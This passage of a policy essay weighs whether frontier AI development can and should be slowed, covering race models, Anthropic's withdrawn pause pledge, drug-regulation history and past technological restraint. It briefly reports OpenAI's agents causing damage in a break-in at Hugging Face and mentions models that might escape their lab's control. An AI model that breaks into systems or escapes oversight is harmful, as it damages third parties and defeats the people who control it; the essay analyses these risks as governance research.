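or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Here *n* is the number of teams. The range of capability among them is μ, measured in units of what a team gains by dropping all its precautions. Their enmity is *e*, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

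When μ is 2 and *e* is 1, two teams take every precaution and there is no disaster. The chance of disaster is 33 per cent with three teams and 60 per cent with five. A team in a crowded race gives the danger less weight because it probably won't win, so its own carelessness probably won't matter.

Disaster also becomes more likely when teams know how capable they are. In the same two-team race, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33 per cent if each team learns its own capability, and to 42 per cent if each also learns the other's. A team takes risks to catch up when it learns it is weak, or to stay ahead when it sees a rival close behind.

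Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both results. Adding teams makes the race safer if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. If skill matters less and there is little enmity between teams, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

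### Three labs, 18 months or 69

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated how much the two forces might matter in a scenario with three frontier labs. The scenario begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI, and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5 per cent of its compute for safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Each lab's compute doubles every six months regardless of this choice.

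The *hazard* is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. It grows as models become more capable, and it is higher while they are improving quickly. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each stage, but it also spends longer there.

Gan compared a race with a common rule, meaning a single research share for all three labs, chosen to maximise their joint expected payoff.

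| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, but no prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab that delays by one month loses 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff because the money arrives later, and another 2.5 per cent because a rival becomes more likely to win the commercial prize. The lab is also one of three sources of danger, so its delay removes only a third as much danger as a delay by all three would. It will therefore delay only if a month's delay by all three would improve the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at least three times 2.75 per cent, or a little over 8 per cent. Under a common rule, all three labs slow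 down together and their odds of winning don't change, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it improves that chance by just 0.25 per cent.

The two forces multiply each other, and together they lead the labs to spend 50 per cent of their compute on capability research. If arriving early brought no prize, the labs would spend 0.33 per cent. If they still competed for the prize but each counted the full danger its research added, they would spend 3.1 per cent.

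One lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, because they are still competing with each other. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring. By Gan's formula, the cautious lab's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 per cent.

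Requiring more safety research without restricting speed also has a limited effect. If every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, the racing labs would raise their research share to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 per cent. If the labs also followed a common rule on research, the chance would be about 4 per cent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not pace, to leave the race as fast as before.

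These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of labs are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to. The model therefore can't show that labs really race this fast. If they do, it implies that a year's head start must multiply a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

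Even if racing carried only a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, a much less alarming assumption, a common rule would still reduce it to about 4 per cent. Surveys of AI researchers give lower median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though their questions weren't specifically about a full-speed race. If the chance from racing were below about 12 per cent, the model would no longer fit the assumed speed, because labs would put more than half their compute into research even without a prize for arriving first.

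The 69-month figure is not a practical target. A research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a halt, and progress continues in the model mainly because compute grows nearly 3,000-fold over the period. Investors might not pay for that many chips if AI systems barely improved. The rule also maximises the labs' payoff, which leaves out the harm a delay would do to people waiting for better medicine and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

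### When it pays to slow down alone

Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the risks, argued in TIME in 2023 that AI need not be an arms race. In an arms race, she argued, the side that gets ahead can win, but in AI the winner may be the AI itself. She compared the labs to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that the ice may break if he sprints, that someone else, Bob, might sprint anyway, and that he can probably sprint more carefully than Bob.

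The two-lab example supports her if racing is dangerous enough. The prizes below are the same as before, and only the danger changes.

| Each racing lab cuts the chance of avoiding catastrophe by | A's payoff if B goes slowly | A's payoff if B races | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Slow 50, race 64 | Slow 16, race 32 | Both race |
| 50% | Slow 50, race 40 | Slow 10, race 12.5 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
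| 70% | Slow 50, race 24 | Slow 6, race 4.5 | Both go slowly |

At 50 per cent, the labs' interests no longer conflict, and each should slow down if it is confident that the other will. At 70 per cent, a lab should slow down even if its rival doesn't.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thought the labs had reached that last situation. Mowshowitz quoted him as writing that "We are not in a Prisoners Dilemma" and that it was not rational for anyone at a frontier lab to be doing capabilities research. Irving also expected that one lab stopping would make it easier for others to follow. He added that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, though he was less sure than two weeks earlier. In the same discussion, Samuel Hammond said the labs felt locked into a prisoner's dilemma with each other.

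Irving and Hammond could both be right, because lab leaders act on how dangerous they believe racing is. An executive who thinks racing cuts the odds of survival by 20 per cent will race, even if it actually cuts them by 70 per cent. If Grace's sprinter thinks he is the careful one, he can also excuse his speed by telling himself that it makes everybody safer.

### What if labs can respond to each other?

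The teams in the 2013 model choose once, and Gan's labs each fix a constant research share, so none of them can slow down in response to a rival slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of that knowledge. Each firm can race or keep to the safe pace.

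Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 from its own progress at full speed and shrink at a rate of 1 from its rival's, and that safety advances at half of full speed. A firm that slows to the safe pace alone gives up half of its own growth, which costs it 1. If its rival slows too, it gets back half of the damage the rival was doing, so the net cost is only 0.5. The outcome then depends on the hazard that racing brings, averaged in a suitable way over the race:

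- Below 0.5, racing is worth the risk even compared with slowing down together, and the firms cannot sustain the safe pace.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both firms racing and both keeping to the safe pace are stable outcomes. Each firm would prefer the second but can't bring it about alone.
- Above 1, a firm gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does, so permanent racing is not stable.

In the middle range, the threat of a renewed race keeps each firm at the safe pace, but only if cheating is discovered quickly. A firm that improves its models in secret gains a lead before its rival can react, and keeps it afterwards. The longer labs keep their best models internal before releasing them, the harder it is to sustain a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access to a lab, who could tell rivals what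 the lab has built.

This seems to contradict the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, but the teams in that model choose only once, so they can use knowledge of a rival only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Firms that keep choosing can also use it to check that the rival has slowed down. Real labs are closer to the second case, because they revise their plans constantly. But information may not be enough without trust. In their earlier paper, where stopping was permanent, Fudenberg and Koh found that if each firm thought its rival was too likely to be the kind that never stops, both would race until a disaster happened.

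The firms in this model all know how large the risk is, but real labs do not. The modeled firms lose only their profits in a disaster, so they have less reason to be careful than society does.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

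Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) blamed "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

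The policy that replaced the pledge looks much like the middle row of the danger table. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model when safety requires it, provided that Anthropic has a significant lead or there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It promises no delay if a less careful rival is close behind. Anthropic revised the policy in April to clarify that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but rivals can't plan around that option as they could around a commitment.

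In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides competition. It wrote that the danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after stronger models had appeared. The company also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and security standards that no company could meet without government help.

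The episode fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because a company that found its promise inconvenient would have given the same explanation. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, a careful lab pausing while careless ones moved ahead, had not yet arisen. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by labs worthless. If that report is right, the change also reduced the trust that a joint slowdown would need.

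Some of the record is more encouraging. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse, with a burden it called reasonable. Labs evidently copy each other's precautions when the burden is small. A lab will sometimes take on a larger burden alone, at least for a short time, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training after the 2026 break-ins.

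### Drifting into danger

Race models assume that companies weigh the danger and decide to accept it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which nobody makes that decision. In *normalization of deviance*, people gradually come to treat a breach of safety standards as normal because nothing has gone wrong so far. The idea comes from research on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. By the night before the disaster, those who wanted to delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when those who wanted to go ahead should have had to prove that it was safe.

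Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of this drift and argue that all of them are present at AI labs:

- Pressure to meet schedules makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- Past success creates false confidence.
- Information gets stuck between departments, as when operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant could not tell what was happening inside the reactor in 1979.
- Outside supervision weakens. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and frontier labs largely write and apply their own safety policies.

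The warnings OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face break-in fit this account well. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge fits less well, because the company announced the change and explained why. Anthropic also says it applied the stricter protections when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, which is the opposite of drift.

One weakness of the comparison is that Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters. They acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Many organisations work under tight schedules for decades without a catastrophe. Still, if drift is part of the problem, an agreement among labs to slow down would solve only some of it. Staff would have more time to investigate an alarm, but someone would still have to treat it as a reason to stop.

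## What is the case for letting the market set the pace?

Slowing AI labs down wouldn't necessarily benefit everyone else, even if competition makes the labs go faster than any of them wants. Competition may lead a lab to skimp on testing, but it also pushes the lab to cut prices and release models that a monopolist might have kept to itself. Defenders of market pace also argue that nobody can know in advance which uses of AI to hold back, that delay leads to avoidable deaths, and that the power to slow AI is itself dangerous. Some of their arguments support improving the strongest models quickly, while others support only spreading existing models quickly.

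### The knowledge problem

In 1964, a few years after he invented the laser, Theodore Maiman told the New York Times that it was "a solution seeking a problem". Lasers now read barcodes, carry telephone calls and cut tissue in surgery. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) tells this story in *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* to illustrate the *knowledge problem*. Even the inventor of a technology cannot foresee its best uses, so officials who steer it away from harm may also steer it away from its greatest benefits.

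Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. He argued that society can deal with other problems as they appear. Thierer credits this approach, including the Section 230 shield for websites, with the success of American internet companies.

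EIG applies the argument to "so-so" technologies, which replace workers without making firms much more productive. Self-checkout tills are the usual example. Some economists want governments to steer AI away from such uses, but officials would first have to predict whether a tool will replace workers or help them, how much it will raise output, and whether other firms will hire the workers it displaces. They would also have to guess which later inventions will depend on it. When AT&T replaced its telephone operators with mechanical switches, many of the women who lost their jobs never recovered, though younger women found other work. Those switches led to today's digital networks. EIG would have had the government help the operators without interfering with the switches.

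This is a good argument against letting officials choose which uses of AI survive. It is a weaker argument against limiting how fast the frontier moves, because nobody needs to know a model's best use to decide to test it for another six months. A delay postpones unforeseen uses but doesn't prevent them unless the rule outlives its purpose. And since users discover most new uses, the knowledge problem is a stronger argument for wide deployment and diffusion than for rapid capability progress.

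People also know little about harms. Thierer would fix problems once they appear, which works well for a software bug but took 22 years to produce a verdict against Meta. EIG also accepts that public money helped create the early internet, GPS and mRNA vaccines, but argues that people who award research grants don't have to predict the effect on jobs. That is true, but funding is still a form of steering.

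### What a drug law cost

About 60 million people die every year. If AI will one day prevent one death in twenty, each year of delay means 3 million more deaths. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and comparing such preventable deaths to murder.

The best-studied example of the harm caution can do is a 1962 American drug law. In the early 1960s, women in Europe who had taken the sedative thalidomide gave birth to babies with severe deformities. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept the drug off the American market under an existing law that required companies to show a drug was safe. But companies had handed out more than 2.5 million experimental tablets, and ten deformed babies were born to American women who took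 them, according to Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. Congress responded with the 1962 law, which required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, removed the FDA's deadline for objecting to a drug, and gave the agency control over tests on people.

Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) examined whether patients had gained from the law. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman built a statistical model, based mainly on the size of the drug market, that fit the earlier numbers well. It projected that companies would have introduced 41 new drugs a year without the law, so he attributed the whole drop to the law.

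Fewer drugs might be a good thing if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman therefore estimated *consumer surplus*, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. Before the law, each year's new drugs gave buyers a surplus of about $52 million a year. Afterwards the figure was about $10 million. Because a drug stays useful for years, he converted the lost $42 million a year into a single sum, using an interest rate of 10 per cent:

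42 / 0.10 = $420 million

He then checked whether doctors had been overrating new drugs before 1962. If they had, they should have gone off them with experience. But the typical new drug held 8.3 per cent of its market one year after its introduction and 8.3 per cent four years after. With further adjustments, his estimates for 1970 were:

| Effect of the 1962 law on patients | Value per year |
|---|---|
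| Useful drugs that never appeared | Loss of $300–400 million |
| Less money wasted on drugs that don't work | Gain of $100–150 million at most, and probably less than half that |
| Higher prices because of weaker competition | Loss of about $50 million |
| Net effect | Like a tax of 5–10% on all drug purchases |

Peltzman also concluded that the law had reduced waste only by reducing new drugs of every kind, so an arbitrary quota would have done about as well. That should worry supporters of a general slowdown in AI, which would likewise hold back good and bad products alike unless someone used the time to tell them apart.

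### How well has the study held up?

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything his model couldn't explain. Chemists may have used up the easiest discoveries in the 1950s. Better toxicology was making tests more expensive anyway, and thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that fewer new drugs would have reached testing even if the FDA had done nothing.

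Britain offers a rough check, since British companies and doctors had lived through the same scare. Peltzman reported that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. If Britain shows what would have happened without the law, the law reduced the number of new drugs in America by a little over half, compared with two-thirds in his model for those years. Peltzman thought the British comparison understated the damage, because British companies also gave up on drugs that they couldn't hope to sell in America.

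Peltzman's assumption that buyers soon notice useless drugs looks more doubtful. After 1962 the FDA had to review the drugs it had approved for safety alone. Of about 3,400 products, it had found about 2,225 effective for at least one use by 1984, according to FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. About a third had not passed, although doctors had been free to prescribe them for decades. This suggests that Peltzman underestimated the waste, but it doesn't overturn his result, because his main estimates left out combinations of older drugs, a group that experts criticised heavily, and because a count of products doesn't measure how much people spent on them.

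The study also didn't measure safety. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (2026) says it found no measurable improvement in drug safety from the law, but Peltzman left that question to a longer work, whose analysis Seidman called "highly speculative". Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* therefore goes well beyond what Peltzman showed in 1973 when it claims that the law has led to six decades of lost lives.

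### Victims nobody can name

The harm from approving a dangerous drug is easier to see than the harm from delaying a good one, because people who die for lack of a drug never learn that it could have saved them. Alexander Schmidt, an FDA commissioner in the 1970s, complained that he could not find a single congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that attacked approvals were too frequent to count. Seidman reported that the FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, because one official who could block them distrusted the drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs.

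At a 1973 Senate hearing, Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one important drug that the British had and Americans lacked. Peltzman mentioned two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, but said that he was an economist and that his case also rested on drugs nobody had developed. The following year a senior FDA official retracted the agency's earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing. The FDA had been too slow with heart drugs, but one of the drugs it delayed was practolol, which its makers soon withdrew from general use because it had damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens.

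Congress never repealed the requirement to prove that a drug works, but it and the FDA have since made many exceptions. Over half of the drugs approved between 1980 and 2022 had at least one special designation or used a faster route, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* found that the quick approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". Other shortcuts have gone less well. The FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, on condition that its maker prove by May 2021 that it worked. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes how the company won approval for two similar drugs on the same kind of evidence before any such proof existed. Patients and companies fight to keep a drug once it is on sale, so an early release is hard to reverse even when a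 regulator has the legal power to reverse it.

How much caution makes sense depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The usual standard for drug trials allows a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. For pancreatic cancer, *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites a calculation that the best threshold is 24 to 28 per cent, because a dying patient loses much less by trying a useless drug than by missing a good one. By the same reasoning, a government could let an AI tool that drafts letters go on sale immediately and still demand strong evidence of safety before a lab trains a model that might escape the lab's control.

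### Would slower AI mean later cures?

Peltzman warned that his method did not work for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs. People who want to slow AI fear such extreme outcomes, and so do many who want to speed it up. His method also measures value to buyers, which is reasonable for a pill that mostly affects the person who swallows it. But if AI agents break into a company that never bought them, the damage won't appear in anyone's demand for AI.

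AI is already bringing benefits. EIG points to faster drug discovery, better cancer screening and fewer newborn deaths in developing countries. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, published in 2025, radiologists who used AI found 29 per cent more breast cancers than those who didn't, with 44 per cent less scan reading. If those results hold elsewhere, health services that delay adopting such tools are missing cancers the tools would help them find.

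But the Swedish trial began in 2021 and used specialised software for reading mammograms, so slower progress in frontier AI would not have delayed it. Most of the medical benefits measured so far are reasons for hospitals to adopt existing tools sooner. The harm from delay is a reason to build more capable models quickly only where a cure needs a model that nobody has built yet. Amodei's hopes for new cures depend on such models, but they are a forecast, and he still supports pacing.

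### Speed as a source of safety

Wealth and technology have made most dangers less deadly. An earthquake kills fewer people in a city that can afford strong buildings, and a new virus kills fewer where laboratories can design a vaccine within days. Each year without better tools is another year of exposure to pandemics and other dangers unrelated to AI. Andreessen claims in his manifesto that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or earlier technology created it.

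*Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, takes this further. The movement began online in 2022, and its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Its supporters argue that life and markets naturally evolve to capture more energy and intelligence, and that people should speed up this process without trying to control where it leads. But even if the universe does tend towards more intelligence, the result isn't necessarily good for people, since natural processes such as the evolution of diseases can harm them.

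Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, regards safety as one of the things progress produces, so he wants faster work on safety rather than slower work on everything. The order in which inventions arrive matters. Cars were on the roads for decades before seat belts were common, and people died in the meantime. Faster progress in general would have brought both forward without necessarily closing the gap between them. Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed "defensive acceleration", or speeding up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, ahead of those that help attackers.

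This is the argument for market pace that most directly supports rapid capability progress, because stronger models may design better vaccines and find security flaws before criminals do. But it becomes a case for steering once the order of inventions matters. A market will produce defences in the right order only if somebody pays for them in time, and most of the people a pandemic would kill are not customers of the lab that could have prevented it. Rich societies also became safer partly because they paid for sewers, inspectors and building codes that markets had not supplied on their own.

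### Who would control the brakes?

To slow AI down, somebody must know who is training which models and be able to stop them. A government with that power could use it to punish a company that criticised the president, or to keep the strongest models for its own army and police. Accelerationists raise this worry throughout their writing, and many people who dislike the large AI companies share it.

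A related fear is *regulatory capture*, in which regulation ends up serving the industry it is supposed to restrain. EIG thinks AI is especially prone to it because there are few frontier labs, they know far more about their models than any official does, and a costly rule hurts a start-up more than a large company. Critics made a similar charge against the labs that asked for a slower pace in 2026.

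The evidence on regulatory capture is mixed. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, told the podcast Conversations with Tyler (2021) that capture is hard to prove because nobody can see what an uncaptured agency would have done. Large, established firms often get faster approvals, but he showed mathematically that this can happen even if the regulator favours nobody, because officials know more about firms they have dealt with before. Start-ups can therefore face longer waits even without favouritism. Later research suggested that the 1962 law reduced innovation most at small drug companies, though Peltzman had found it hard to explain the law as a disguised cartel.

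Carpenter also described how American regulators wrote a rule restricting banks' trading after the 2008 financial crisis. They held hundreds of meetings before publishing a draft for comment, and he recalled that about 90 per cent were with large banks, their lawyers or their trade associations. In a separate study, Brian Libgober found that the shares of banks that had met the Federal Reserve rose unusually in the hour after it announced proposed rules. Carpenter would bring consumer and labour groups into such meetings earlier rather than give up on rules. He also disputes the claim that regulation only grows, pointing out that American governments control far fewer prices than they once did.

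Leaving the pace to the market doesn't keep power dispersed either. If one frontier lab pulls far ahead, its managers could hold as much power as any ministry, and voters couldn't remove them. The danger of concentrated power is a reason to prefer rules that leave officials little discretion, such as liability in court or a published safety standard that exempts small developers, but it gives little reason to prefer a faster or slower pace. People who care about dispersed power would be no better off with a fast race that ended with one dominant company than with a slow one run by a ministry. Rules in one country also wouldn't settle what China does.

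### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives a different reason not to panic about the frontier. It argues that AI is a tool that people can stay in charge of, and that it will change society only as fast as organisations can absorb it. The paper also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. Where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind invention. Bad experiences with new tools make hospitals careful. For example, Epic, which sells software for hospital records, built a program to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

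If this is right, a sudden jump in capability will not produce an equally sudden jump in unemployment or in cures. This removes one reason to slow AI progress, but it also means a slowdown would do less harm. If hospitals need ten years to reorganise around AI, for example, they lose little when the next model arrives a year late.

Some of the limits on AI's effects are rules. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, include regulation and professional norms among these limits, along with organisational inertia and political resistance. Hospitals, for example, are cautious partly because of drug approval, medical licences and the threat of lawsuits. It would be inconsistent to cite these as reasons not to worry about AI and then campaign to abolish them.

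*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that superintelligent AI would bring far greater changes than earlier technologies did, and suggests that people like the original essay mainly because they want it to be true. Even if they do, that isn't evidence against the essay. The break-in at Hugging Face is a more serious problem for the essay, because OpenAI's agents did the damage without any slow-moving organisation having to adopt anything first. Criminals can also use AI without going through the compliance checks that slow companies down. And if AI takes over the research that produces its successors, only the lab itself has to adapt, and it has strong reasons to move quickly.

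Kapoor and colleagues take that last possibility seriously and are testing it. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. The team sees a widening gap between open-ended tasks and tasks where a computer can check the answer, on which AI has improved rapidly. Amodei believes AI is already speeding up its own development. Both views could be right, since much of AI research consists of writing and testing code, which computers can check.

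Kapoor and colleagues doubt that slowing capabilities is the main way to keep society safe, but they don't conclude that governments should leave AI alone. They accept that a slower pace can provide valuable time, but object when the aim is to protect the status quo. One of their examples is resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. They argue that people who learn that clinical trials will delay AI-designed medicines should ask how to make the trials faster. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more *resilient*, or better able to withstand attacks and accidents that nobody prevented. A hospital that can keep treating patients while its computers are down is safer whichever lab's model caused the failure. Markets tend to underfund such preparation because much of the benefit goes to people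 who didn't pay for it.

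## Have societies ever slowed or stopped a technology?

Societies have slowed or stopped several technologies, sometimes for decades and at great expense. Biologists paused some of their own genetic experiments in 1974, and Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987 and still has none. People who think AI can't be slowed rightly point out that many such technologies were worth little to the people who gave them up. But at least two were valuable, though neither is very much like AI.

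### Does competition leave any choice?

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that societies can only adapt to it. Many historians reject this because, when they study an invention closely, they find people arguing about what to build. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, defends a stronger version that he calls *military-economic adaptationism*. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that technology merely opens the door and competition "forces us through". In his view, a country can ignore a new technology until a rival adopts it and becomes richer or better armed, and then the country must adopt it too or lose its resources to the rival.

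Dafoe's main example is Japan. Its Tokugawa rulers, who came to power in the early 1600s, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Historians doubt that guns disappeared as completely as he suggests, since many farmers kept them to scare animals off their crops. But Japan did fall far behind in weapons. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and said he would return with more ships. Within 15 years Japan had a new government, which set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

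Competition ended Japan's restraint, but only after about 200 years, because the sea kept rivals away. Dafoe's theory predicts that a country can't hold out forever against stronger neighbours, but not how long it can hold out, and Amodei is asking for only an extra year or two. Dafoe also accepts that military competition has weakened in modern times. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, and most of those states gave them up. Many were able to because an ally with nuclear weapons had promised to defend them.

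In *Power and Progress*, the economists Acemoglu and Johnson argue that people choose the path technology takes, and that the powerful usually make that choice. In medieval Europe, windmills and watermills raised farm output, but landowners kept the gains and peasants stayed as poor as before. Acemoglu and Johnson want AI companies to build tools that make workers more productive instead of machines that replace them. Caprettini (2023), reviewing the book, found the idea persuasive but wanted more examples of paths that societies rejected. The criticism is fair, because landowners did adopt the mills. Competition may force a country to adopt a technology, but it doesn't determine who benefits, so Acemoglu and Johnson have a better case that societies can change a technology's direction than that they can slow it down.

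Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that restraint with technology is common. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including human cloning, fracking and geoengineering. She also writes that the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. She also argues that economic incentives are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

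A list can't show why each technology was slow, so AI Impacts, the research group Grace co-founded, has studied a few cases in more depth. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where somebody gave up a technology they could have expected to gain a lot from, because it would have harmed others. This demanding definition excludes companies that drop a product because it would lose money or only to protect themselves.

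### Biologists pause their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, creating recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had joined bacterial genes to a virus that can cause tumours in animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried about what would happen if such molecules got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg put off his next experiments. Some scientists thought such caution was a mistake. At a meeting in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that precautions would delay progress against cancer and that researchers who believed in that mission should accept some risk, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

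By that summer, other researchers had given *E. coli* a gene for resisting an antibiotic. On 26 July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the danger. Many scientists objected, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume work under strict rules.

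The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in July 1976. Ordinary experiments needed only standard laboratory practice, while the most dangerous needed airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some experiments also required a weakened strain of *E. coli*, of which only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Congress never made the rules law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored them, and private companies followed them voluntarily (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

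The pause lasted seven months, and the fears behind it were mostly wrong. Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented hazard to public health. The NIH relaxed its rules as the evidence came in, though by 1979 even Maxine Singer, who had helped organise the conference, thought the agency was moving too slowly. Berg believed the pause had won the public's trust and helped prevent harsher laws. If so, it may have delayed biology very little overall.

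Berg doubted that the same approach would work where people had a lot of money at stake or had already taken sides. Some money was at stake even in the 1970s, since Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the pause. But the biotechnology industry did not yet exist, and the scientists who agreed to stop were mostly giving up a few months' lead over one another.

### A supersonic airliner and two edited babies

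In 1963 President Kennedy committed the American government to helping develop a supersonic airliner, largely because Britain and France were building one, Concorde. The government agreed to pay most of the development costs, and Boeing won the contract. Opponents objected to the expense, airport noise, possible damage to the ozone layer, and the sonic booms people would hear beneath the flight path. In March 1971 Congress voted to stop the funding, after taxpayers had spent roughly $1 billion, and Boeing abandoned the project. Two years later the government banned civilian supersonic flights over land. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift that ban.

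Supporters of the aircraft had warned that Europe and the Soviet Union would take over the market, but there turned out to be hardly any market. Only 14 Concordes entered regular airline service, and its Soviet counterpart carried passengers for less than a year. Warnings about foreign rivals aren't always wrong, but Congress was right to ignore this one.

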